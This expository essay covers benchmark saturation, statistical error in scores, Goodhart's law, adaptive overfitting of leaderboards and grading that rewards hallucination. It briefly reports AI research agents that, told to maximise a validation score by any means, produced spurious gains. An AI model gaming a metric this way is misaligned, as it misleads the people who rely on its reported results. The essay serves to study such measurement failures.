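# Benchmark saturation and its effect on what AI development optimises for

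## What a benchmark score measures and when a benchmark is saturated

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. One benchmark might hold 500 school chemistry questions and an answer key; another might hold a few hundred bugs from real software, with programs that check whether a proposed fix works. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that scores also guide decisions about which systems to deploy and inform regulation. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close together near the top that their scores no longer show which is better, as tends to happen over time. Researchers usually respond by writing a harder test, and the cycle repeats. Some critics think the deeper problem is that a field that aims for high scores will produce systems that score well but are not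 much more dependable than before.

### The parts of a test

A benchmark tests a model, which is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the parameters by training, an automatic process that adjusts them over many examples to reduce some measure of error. The test set is the collection of items the model must respond to, and the scoring rule determines how an output earns credit, for instance by matching an answer key. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their scores.

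The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. A model will probably score higher on arithmetic if the harness gives it a calculator and three attempts at each problem instead of one, even though its parameters have not changed. A published score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) quotes the textbook definition of machine learning, in which a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience. The definition leaves open which items to test the program on. The training examples are unsuitable, because a program that only stored every training question with its answer would score 100% on those questions and be useless on any other. Researchers therefore hold some items back from training and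 score the model on them.

Sharing the held-out items makes scores from different laboratories comparable. If every laboratory wrote its own test, a higher score could come from a better system or an easier test, and outsiders could not tell which. When everyone uses the same test and rules, a difference in scores has to come from the systems, the harnesses or luck. This assumes that the items stayed out of everyone's training data, which is easy to ensure when that data is a small hand-made dataset and hard when it includes much of the public web.

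### How far to trust a two-point lead

Suppose a system answers 400 of 500 questions correctly. Its score is 80%, and as a fact about those 500 questions that is beyond dispute. What people want from the score is wider: how well the system does at this kind of question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions as a random draw from an imaginary, endless stock of similar ones. Another draw would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much scores would typically vary from draw to draw. For items that are simply right or wrong it is

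SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the score as a fraction and n the number of items. Here that makes √(0.8 × 0.2/500), about 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin, about 3.5 points either way, so the result sits comfortably with a true rate anywhere between 76.5% and 83.5%.

If a rival scores 82% on the same test, the gap between the two scores has a margin of error of about 4.9 points, assuming the results are independent. This is wider than the margin on either score because both scores carry error. A two-point lead is well within that margin and may be noise. At these scores, the test would need roughly 3,000 items for a two-point lead to equal the margin of error.

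Comparing the two systems question by question narrows the margin with little extra work, and Miller recommends it wherever analysts have the item-by-item results. Both systems answered the same questions and will tend to get the same ones wrong, so part of the random variation from the choice of questions affects both scores equally and cancels in the comparison. If their right and wrong answers have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls from 4.9 points to about 3.4, which is still larger than the two-point lead.

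Miller's example compares two fictional models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought". Dreadnought wins two of three tests by about three points each, and Galleon wins the third by 2.5 points. Counting wins favours Dreadnought, but only Galleon's lead is larger than its margin of error in the paired calculation. Galleon's win comes on a test of 5,000 questions, while Dreadnought's come on a test of 164 questions and one that repeats 250 questions in ten languages.

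Ten translations of one question provide less evidence than ten independent questions, and ignoring this can greatly understate a score's standard error. Miller calculated the standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions based on 588 passages, and found that it was about three times as large when the calculation accounted for the shared passages.

Models also add noise, because they usually choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting a software library for these calculations, points out that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions. In a case that Miller works through, with difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial, even unlimited repeats remove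 only two thirds of the variance.

The standard error measures only precision, and it assumes that the items were drawn at random. Benchmark developers rarely draw items that way. They write or collect them, and the resulting set may be unrepresentative in ways that no formula can detect. It is therefore safer to treat the standard error as a lower bound on the uncertainty than as the whole of it.

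### Saturation and what people confuse with it

A benchmark's discriminative power is its ability to show a difference between two systems that is larger than the measurement error. It loses this ability near the top of its scale. On the 500-item test, halving a system's error rate from 40% to 20% raises its score by 20 points, well above the margin of error of about 5.5. Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% is proportionally the same improvement, but it raises the score by only one point, which is within the margin of about 1.5. The formula for the margin is rough this close to the top, where the comparison is between ten wrong answers and five, but it correctly shows that the benchmark becomes less able to separate systems.

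Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the noise ceiling, the highest score a system can reach through correct answers alone, below 100%. If the key is wrong for 25 of the 500 items, a flawless system scores 95%, and a system that scores 97% must have matched some of the key's wrong answers.

Akhtar and colleagues define a benchmark as saturated when the best systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the ceiling. By default they compare the top five systems on a leaderboard, so whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which systems are being compared. A test that no longer separates the five strongest models in the world may still be good for ranking small models that run on a phone.

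Some researchers have instead defined saturation as the point where systems match a human baseline. Akhtar and colleagues rightly object that human baselines are often missing or inconsistent. Their stronger objection is that a benchmark can still distinguish between systems that have passed the human baseline. If people average 85% and three systems score 88%, 92% and 96% on several thousand items, the test still ranks the systems easily.

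Scores can also bunch at a low level, which is called stagnation. If the five best systems all score between 39% and 41%, the benchmark cannot rank them, but it is not finished, because more than half of it remains unsolved. The models might all share a weakness, or the benchmark might be too noisy or too insensitive to register real differences. A stagnant benchmark can distinguish between systems again when a new kind of system arrives, such as one that uses tools or reasons at length before it answers. In practice, stagnation and saturation are hard to tell apart because hardly any benchmark has a trustworthy estimate of its ceiling. The saturation index that Akhtar and colleagues compute from leaderboards uses the best score so far as a stand-in.

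Whether a saturated benchmark shows that a task is solved depends on its validity, which is whether it measures the ability that people take it to measure. If every leading system gets every item right on a broad, well-made test of adding two-digit numbers, the systems can add two-digit numbers, and it is sensible to retire the test. But full marks on a multiple-choice medical examination don't show that a system can treat patients. Akhtar and colleagues mention in a footnote that saturation is not always bad, since a task can be regarded as solved when a valid test of it saturates. The point deserves more attention, because complaints about saturation often assume that something has gone wrong.

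### When people aim at the score

People who suspect that something has gone wrong usually cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people aim at it. The law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted a quantity they could steer in order to steer inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. Charles Goodhart was then an economist at the Bank of England, and his early work had suggested that money was quite a stable guide to output and prices (Hartmann, Huang and Schoenmaker, 2018, *The Changing Fortunes of Central Banking*). Britain adopted its new system in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described the experience of operating it as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

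By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a recollection published on a central-banking blog, Goodhart says the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a 1975 conference in Sydney, he remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation. Hartmann and colleagues take a blunter version from the 1984 text, which omits "tend" so that the regularity simply collapses. The milder wording is more useful here because a score can lose only part of its meaning.

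The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay about the auditing of British universities. Hood and Piotrowska point out in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* that Strathern was following an earlier writer, Keith Hoskin. Strathern then applied the idea to examinations, arguing that the more everyone expects a student to get an upper second-class degree, the less well that degree distinguishes between students.

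This resembles saturation, but either can happen without the other. A benchmark can saturate because systems improved at the task without anyone targeting the test. A score can also become a poor measure of ability at 50%, far from any ceiling, if developers find ways to raise it without improving the underlying ability. Hood and Piotrowska describe a problem with government accounts that also applies to benchmarks. Once there is a reward for reporting a higher figure, any rise in the figure combines a real change with the effect of the reward, and the figure alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

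Thomas and Uminsky argue that the law applies to AI with special force, since training a model just *is* the optimisation of a measure. This is literally true of the error measure that training reduces. A benchmark score normally gets in by a more roundabout route, through the people who decide what data to buy, which version of a model to release and which results to print. (Formal versions of Goodhart's law distinguish several ways in which such pressure spoils a measure.)

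Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone intending it: someone posts a test question with its solution on a forum, a developer's software collects that page along with millions of others, and the model later recites the solution. Training on the test task means training on material that resembles a benchmark's tasks without containing its items. A developer who knows that a popular test consists of four-option chemistry questions might commission 50,000 new ones and train on those. No rule forbids this, and the model may well learn some chemistry, but it also learns the format, and a rival that spent its money elsewhere drops down the leaderboard without having become any worse. Hood and Piotrowska retell a Soviet cartoon about a nail factory that meets its annual target, set in tons, by making one enormous nail.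 The comparison is slightly unfair, since training on the chemistry questions may be useful in its own right, but the score can't show how useful.

Critics fear that developers neglect reliability, which is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, and how limited the harm from its errors is, as distinct from its average score. Two systems could both average 80% on the 500-item test, one by answering the same 400 questions correctly every time and the other by having an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on each run. A single run would give them similar scores and standard errors. After five runs, the consistent system would have 400 questions it had never failed, while the erratic one would have about 164. A user could learn which questions to keep away from the consistent system, but the erratic system's errors would follow no pattern to learn.

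### Three claims

Arguments about benchmarks often conflate claims that need different evidence. One claim is that benchmarks lose information, so that scores which once separated the best systems stop doing so. Score tables with realistic error margins can provide much of the evidence needed to test this. Claims about how quickly it happens also require dates. A benchmark that lasted fifteen years and one that lasted fifteen months may end up equally uninformative, but only the second leaves its users urgently needing a replacement.

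The most consequential claim, about selection, is that evaluation culture favours narrow gains in capability over reliability. Evaluation culture means the shared habits by which researchers and companies choose tests, report scores and reward those who raise them. Leaderboards alone cannot establish this claim, even when many systems score near the top. Establishing it requires evidence of what developers aimed at and whether their systems became more dependable as scores rose. If benchmarks saturated within months because systems had improved across the board, including in reliability, the claims about information and speed would be true but the claim about selection would be false.

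## Theory: why a score tells less once systems are selected for it

A system that tops a benchmark is usually able, but it has often also had some luck, or some preparation that suits that particular test. A simple model shows how to divide its lead between the two. It treats a system's score as a sum,

M = G + e

where M is the measured score, G is the general ability that people want to know about, in points on the same scale, and e is the test-specific part. Luck in the choice of questions belongs in e. So does anything a system has learned that helps it on this test and nowhere else, such as leaked answers or a knack for the format.

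Suppose that G and e each follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and are independent, so that knowing one gives no clue to the other. On average, the share of a lead in M that reflects G is then

var(G) / (var(G) + var(e))

where var, the variance, is the square of the spread (the standard deviation). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a proof. The effect is regression to the mean: the student who comes top in one examination tends to do a little less well in the next.

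If systems' abilities have a spread of 10 points and the test-specific part of their scores has a spread of 2, ability accounts for 100/104, or 96%, of the variance in scores, so nearly all of a lead is real. If only the best systems are compared, and their abilities have a spread of just 2 points, that share falls to 4/8, or 50%. Half of a lead is now spurious on average, even though nobody has cheated and the test is the same. When two systems are picked at random, the higher scorer is the abler one 94% of the time in the wide field and 75% of the time in the narrow one.

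A test-specific spread of 2 points is a reasonable assumption. It is close to the standard error of an 80% score on a 500-item test, though part of that error cancels when systems are compared.

Selecting systems by score makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. If the versions' abilities have a spread of only 1 point, and e, the part of the score that doesn't reflect ability, has a spread of 2, then ability accounts for only 20% of the variance in scores. On average the winner scores about 3.4 points above the mean of the ten but is only about 0.7 points better. If every company does this to the same degree, all their scores are too high but the ranking doesn't change. If some companies also train on the test task much harder than others, the spread of e grows. If it rises from 2 points to 4 while the leaders'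 abilities keep a spread of 2, ability's share of the variance falls from 50% to 20%. Competition for the top place may therefore be adding spurious differences between the leaders while saturation shrinks the real ones.

Even then, a higher score is still a reason to expect higher ability, because with independent normal terms the expected value of G always rises with M, however strong the selection. Gao and colleagues tested selection on reward models, which predict how highly people will rate an answer. They optimised systems against one reward model and used another as the "gold" standard of quality, and the gold score first rose and then fell. Independent normal noise cannot produce that fall, so they concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or some other mechanism was at work.

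### When the highest scores mislead

The shape of the noise is the subject of El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They use the same model and look only at the top scorers, say the top 1%. Within that group, they ask, does a higher score still go with higher ability, and what happens as the group gets smaller? Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, later worked out two cases in which ability and the test-specific part are related. The results depend heavily on the assumptions:

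| Work | General ability | Test-specific part | Independent? | Result as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Yes | Correlation reaches zero and average ability levels off |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Normal | Normal | Yes | Correlation fades towards zero, very slowly |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law with finite variance | Yes | Correlation turns negative; average ability rises, then falls back |
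| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Power law | Power law | Yes | Correlation approaches 1 if ability has the thicker tail, and can turn negative if the test-specific part has a much thicker one |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Exponential, with no lower limit | Tail thickest where ability is lowest | No | Average ability falls without limit |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Normal, with the larger variance | Normal | No | Correlation fades to zero while average ability keeps rising |
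| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Exponential | Power law, largest where ability is lowest | No | Average ability falls to its minimum |

A normal distribution has thin tails, meaning that extreme values are rare: values more than four or five standard deviations from the average almost never appear. If the standard deviation is 10 points for ability and 2 for the test-specific part of the score, the correlation between score and ability is 0.98 over all systems, 0.84 within the top 1%, and nearly 0.7 within the top one in a million. No leaderboard is that selective, so Goodhart's law has little effect when ability varies widely and the tails are thin.

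A power law has a thick tail, meaning that most values are small but a few are enormous. This can reverse the relationship between score and ability, so that the weaker systems in a selected group have higher scores on average. The reversal happens because the systems that need the most luck to reach a high score also tend to exceed it by the most. Suppose the test-specific part follows a power law with exponent 5, and consider only systems that score at least 80. A system with an ability of 74 needs at least 6 extra points to qualify, and such systems that qualify gain 8 on average, for a score of 82. A system with an ability of 65 needs at least 15 extra points. Few such systems qualify, but those that do gain 20 on average, for a score of 85.

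This can begin at quite mild levels of selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, with a discrepancy of this kind, it may be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than the ratio of the two spreads, which is one fifth for spreads of 2 and 10. Selection with these spreads can therefore be harmless or dangerous depending on the tail, and the overall correlation of 0.98 would not show which.

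A percentage score can't follow a power law indefinitely, because it stops at 100. The theorems are also mostly asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as selection becomes extremely strong or the discrepancy extremely small. But the mechanism only requires the discrepancy to be lopsided over the range that matters. Leaked answers might well make it lopsided, if most systems gain nothing from them and a few gain 30 points.

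The two papers define "weak" and "strong" differently. In the 2024 paper, Goodhart's law is weak when the correlation among top scorers falls to about zero, and strong when it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi instead classify cases by where average ability ends up. In their benign form, the correlation vanishes but ability still rises to its maximum. The measure then no longer ranks the top scorers, but selecting by it does no harm. In the weak form ability stays below its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. When ability is bounded and the discrepancy is independent of it and follows a power law, Goodhart's law is strong by the older definition but only weak by the newer one, because ability falls no further than the average of the unselected population. The newer definitions seem more useful to someone choosing a system, who cares more about what the chosen system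 can do than about a correlation among the top scorers.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for benchmarks, because the companies with the ablest models may also be the ones that prepare hardest for tests. If ability and the test-specific part are jointly normal with covariance c, the share of a lead that reflects ability becomes

(var(G) + c) / (var(G) + var(e) + 2c)

With spreads of 3 points in ability and 2 in the test-specific part, ability's share is 69% if the two are independent. It drops to 63% if their correlation is 0.5 and rises to 86% if it is −0.5, as it might be if weaker companies lean on test preparation to catch up. These changes are modest. The effect is larger in the thick-tailed case, but there Majka and El-Mhamdi assumed that large discrepancies go with low ability, so it is not very surprising that selecting for large discrepancies selects for low ability.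 More surprisingly, ability fell faster with a thinner tail, the reverse of the pattern under independence, so it isn't safe to assume that thicker tails are generally worse.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

These theorems take the discrepancy as given. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) classify the ways it can arise or grow. They imagine a regulator who has a goal but cannot observe it directly, and so acts on a metric. For benchmarks, the regulator could be a developer choosing between versions of its own model or a customer choosing between products.

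*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect in the formula at the start. Whoever selects for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. This happens to the developer that releases the best-scoring of ten near-identical models, even though it does nothing wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable, since no measure is exact. But *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes it as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because someone who knows roughly how noisy a score is can discount it accordingly.

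In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes systems into a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. On a mathematics test with a noise ceiling of 95%, better mathematicians get higher scores well below the ceiling, but a system that scores 98% has probably seen the answer key or learned its quirks. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolating beyond one's data, and warns that it is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp. Years of reliable results in a benchmark's middle range are therefore little evidence that its top few points are reliable.

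*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone intervenes to raise a measure and the intervention itself breaks the measure's link with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. Marks on two different tests may both rise, but a pupil's mark on one probably becomes a poorer guide to their mark on the other. A developer does much the same by training a model to eliminate implausible options in multiple-choice chemistry questions. The score was informative because skill at elimination used to go along with knowing chemistry. The training improves that skill without adding knowledge of chemistry, so the model's score rises but its answers to open questions don't improve.

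The *adversarial* variant needs a second party with goals of its own. The usual illustration is a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Suppose a bank announces that it will buy whichever model tops a coding leaderboard. The announcement gives a supplier that wants the contract more than it wants to write good software a reason to corrupt the score by training on leaked solutions.

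The variants need different remedies. Adding 5,000 questions would reduce the effect of luck on a score, but it would not remove the benefit of practice at eliminating options if the new questions had the same format. The variants often occur together, though, and the score alone does not show which of them made it lose its meaning. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, studied ten systems from the leaderboard of HotpotQA, a test in which a system answers a question and picks out the sentences that support its answer. The leaderboard scores those sentences by how much they overlap with the ones human annotators chose. These scores correlated poorly with crowdworkers' ratings of the systems' explanations, and they became less informative the more often people used them. Goodhart's law predicts this decline, but several of its variants could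 have caused it.

### Overfitting a test that nobody has seen

A benchmark can lose value even if its questions and answers stay secret. Suppose a team repeatedly changes a model and submits it for scoring, keeping only the changes that raise the score. Some of those changes improve the model, while others only suit those particular questions, and the team cannot distinguish the two using the score alone. After many rounds, the model is partly fitted to the secret test, which is a form of overfitting. Submissions are adaptive when each can depend on the scores of earlier ones. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes adjusting a model's training settings against the test set as common.

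*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) compares how inaccurate scores can be with and without adaptivity, where each model can depend on earlier scores. If a team fixes k models in advance and tests them all on n questions, the largest error in their scores is of the order of √(log k / n). The logarithm grows slowly, so testing a thousand models is not much worse than testing a few. In the adaptive case, if the leaderboard reports every score, the worst-case error is at least of the order of √(k/n).

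Blum and Hardt prove the second result with an attack that needs no skill at the task. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits k sets of random answers, keeps the sets that score at least half, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each set kept gives a little information about the secret answers, and the vote combines it. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the best single submission should score about 52.6% and the majority vote about 61%, though both would score 50% on new questions. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack using 4,000 questions for the leaderboard and another 8,000 held back. The final submission scored well above chance on the leaderboard questions and at chance on the others.

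Their remedy, the Ladder mechanism, restricts what the leaderboard reveals:

1. The organiser computes the score of a new submission in private.
2. If the score beats the previous best by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise the organiser repeats the previous best score, and the team learns only that it has not clearly improved.

With a margin of one percentage point, the Ladder can report only about a hundred improvements, however many submissions a team makes. Most submissions reveal almost nothing, so the exchange between team and leaderboard can take relatively few paths, and a standard statistical bound can cover them all. For k submissions and a test of n examples, the resulting error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The cube root makes this bound weaker than the non-adaptive one for a test of the same size,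 but the dependence on the number of submissions is again logarithmic. Earlier work had shown that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can keep accurate scores for *every* submission once there are many more than n² of them. That limit doesn't apply to the Ladder because its guarantee covers only the best score so far.

Blum and Hardt also applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests. The ranking barely changed. This shows that the mechanism does little harm to honest entrants, but it is a weak test of how well the mechanism protects against overfitting, because little had occurred in that competition. A separate Ladder for each entrant cannot fully protect a test if one team can enter many times. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a bound under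 which the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

Few benchmarks use the Ladder, but Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may imitate it unintentionally. A team that reacts only when a model clearly beats the previous best gets little information from the test. This would help explain why reusing a test often does less damage than it could in the worst case.

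*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) offers a related explanation, which is that successful machine learning methods are usually short to describe. A description of a few words cannot encode the quirks of thousands of test questions. The paper tests this idea with AI research agents on eight datasets. One agent developed a model using a validation set, which is data held back for checking progress. Another received only the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it largely matched the original result. In a separate experiment, agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. When agents had access to the validation data and were told to maximise the score by any means, many of the gains were spurious, and these disappeared when a new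 agent worked from the short description. However, the mathematical guarantee requires the second agent to know nothing about the validation data beforehand, which is hard to be sure of with public datasets as famous as ImageNet.

Modern leaderboards may be less well protected than this suggests, because they often report many scores at once. A model that is not the best overall can still be the best at coding, or the best for someone who weighs coding and safety equally, and each such record reveals something new. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that, for k submissions, the required test size grows only with log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but with √k when the number of criteria is proportional to log k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k and multiplies √k by ten.

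Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks with between five and ten criteria. The attacker saw the task-by-task results of any submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task. This produced a false winner, meaning a submission that ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones, in an average of 95% of trials across the four benchmarks. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, the average was 49%. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. Automated development may come closer to these conditions, since a program that rewrites and retests itself can make many attempts. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a safeguard for such programs, similar in spirit to the Ladder. The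 safeguard reports to the program only whether a change passed and sets an error budget for the whole run.

### How to find the size of the test-specific part

We can't tell from these results how large e is for any actual benchmark, or which kind of tail it has. The model suggests one way to find out: give the same systems a fresh test of the same ability. If the luck and preparation that helped on the old test do not help on the new one, each lead should shrink, on average, to the share that reflects ability. In the narrow field at the start of this section, a system 4 points ahead of the average on the old test should be about 2 points ahead on the new one. A uniform drop in scores, by contrast, could simply mean that the new questions are harder.

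Researchers have made comparisons of this kind, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that its authors were deeply surprised by how little overfitting they revealed. But a new test reveals only the advantages that don't carry over to its questions. If the new questions have the same four-option format as the old ones, practice in eliminating options helps on both, and the comparison wrongly counts that benefit as general ability. The formulas also take the spread of e as given, but it depends partly on how developers divide their effort between the test and everything else.

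## Theory: how scoring rules can steer effort away from reliability

A developer has limited engineering time and computing power, so raising scores leaves less of both for other work. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out a standard economic analysis of such choices in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers an employee with several duties, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Such pay encourages teachers to work harder at what the tests cover, but it may draw their time away from what the tests miss, such as curiosity and creative thinking. If the neglected duties matter enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat wage.

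### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to a developer that divides its effort between c, capability that benchmarks measure well, and r, reliability that they measure poorly. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from data. Each unit of c earns the developer b, through the publicity and sales that follow a high score. Each unit of r earns v, perhaps from customers who notice fewer failures. The total cost of the effort is

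(c² + r²)/2 + kcr

The squares mean that each further unit of effort costs more than the one before. The number k, between −1 and 1, sets how work on one kind of effort affects the cost of the other. A positive k raises that cost, as when both kinds need the same engineers. It falls if k is negative, as when better reasoning raises scores and also prevents blunders.

The developer keeps adding effort of each kind until the next unit costs as much as it earns. That gives two conditions, b = c + kr and v = r + kc, and solving them for r gives

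r = (v − kb)/(1 − k²)

With v fixed at 1, an increase in the reward for scores has these effects:

| k | Reward for scores, b | Effort on capability, c | Effort on reliability, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.73 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.8 | 3.07 | 2.53 |

When the two kinds of effort compete, the higher reward for scores cuts effort on reliability by four fifths, even though the developer values reliability as much as before. When they help each other, the same increase in reward raises effort on reliability by about a quarter. Whether evaluation culture favours narrow capability over reliability therefore depends on the sign of k, which theory alone can't determine. The sign may also differ between aspects of reliability. Practice at arithmetic probably raises a model's score and makes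 its sums more dependable, but it may not teach the model to recognise questions it can't answer.

### When "I don't know" costs points

The benchmark in this example ignores reliability, but some benchmarks penalise it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

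Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has probability p of being right. Guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 350 of a benchmark's 500 questions, and a guess on any of the other 150 would be right one time in five. If one model abstains on those 150, it scores 70%. If the other guesses, it gets 30 more right and scores 76%, but also gives 120 wrong answers. The incentive to guess persists when a benchmark is close to saturation. If the models can reliably answer 95% of the questions, guessing adds only one point, but the leading models may be only one point apart.

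The worked example can accommodate this. If each unit of reliability also lowers the measured score by m, reliability earns v − mb instead of v, and the solution becomes

r = (v − (m + k)b)/(1 − k²)

A higher reward for scores now reduces effort on reliability whenever m + k is above zero. This can happen even if k is negative, because the two kinds of effort may help each other too little to outweigh the points lost. For admitting ignorance, m is clearly positive under right-or-wrong grading. For other parts of reliability, such as giving the same correct answer every time, there is no reason to expect a loss of points.

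Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The nine included the science test GPQA, the coding test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades each response on a scale of one to ten. Even under its rubric, "I don't know" may earn less than a "fair" answer containing a hallucination. Ten is a small sample, and the incentive probably matters more on tests of tasks where users would struggle to spot errors. Someone who asks for a date, for example, may have no easy way to tell that it is wrong, while a programmer can run a doubtful piece of code.

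Hallucinations can arise before scoring plays any part. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, but some facts follow no pattern that would let it work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, and Kalai and colleagues attribute its failure to do so fully to the way benchmarks are graded. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) counts evaluation as only one of four sources of hallucination, alongside mathematical limits, flawed data and the trade-off between creativity and factual accuracy.

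### Two models on SimpleQA

A comparison that OpenAI published shows how much an accuracy score can hide. The test is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the company described the ideal model as one that answers as many questions as possible correctly while minimising incorrect answers. People often quote only the accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article with the same title as the paper, gives all three rates for an older model and a newer one:

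| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

The older model's accuracy is two points higher, barely more than the margin of error on a test of this size, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. When the newer model did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older one. On these rounded figures, a penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. The models differ in much besides their willingness to abstain, so the comparison is not an experiment, but it does show that ranking two models by accuracy can produce the opposite order to the one most users would choose.

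### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to make guessing costly. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets that fraction equal to t and solves for the penalty:

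L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of one point, 75% requires three and 90% requires nine. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 75% as two.) With a one-point penalty, the guesser in the 500-question example gains 30 points and loses 120, so it finishes 90 points behind the model that abstained.

Examiners have long penalised wrong answers in tests for people, for instance in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model ranks higher when it is high and a bold one ranks higher when it is low, so the ranking depends on an undisclosed choice. If the penalty is stated, one model can be best at every setting by adjusting how often it abstains, which researchers can check by comparing its answers and errors across settings. Kalai and colleagues also want stated penalties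 added to established benchmarks, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence if every other test still rewarded guessing.

A journal version appeared in *Nature* the following April. In it, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call questions with stated penalties "open rubrics" and test them on SimpleQA with four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used a simple method for reducing hallucinations:

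1. The model answers the question twice.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

Under ordinary grading, this method reduced errors in all four models but also reduced their accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With stated penalties of one, three and nine points, the method raised every model's score. Kalai and colleagues also report a gain with no penalty, but in that case they changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

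In the same experiment, however, all four models scored below zero without the method when the penalty was three or nine points, so they would have done better to answer nothing. They abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. A fair scoring rule can reveal overconfidence without correcting it. The experiment tested which method would score better, but it did not test whether any developer would then adopt that method.

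### Rewarding abstention in training

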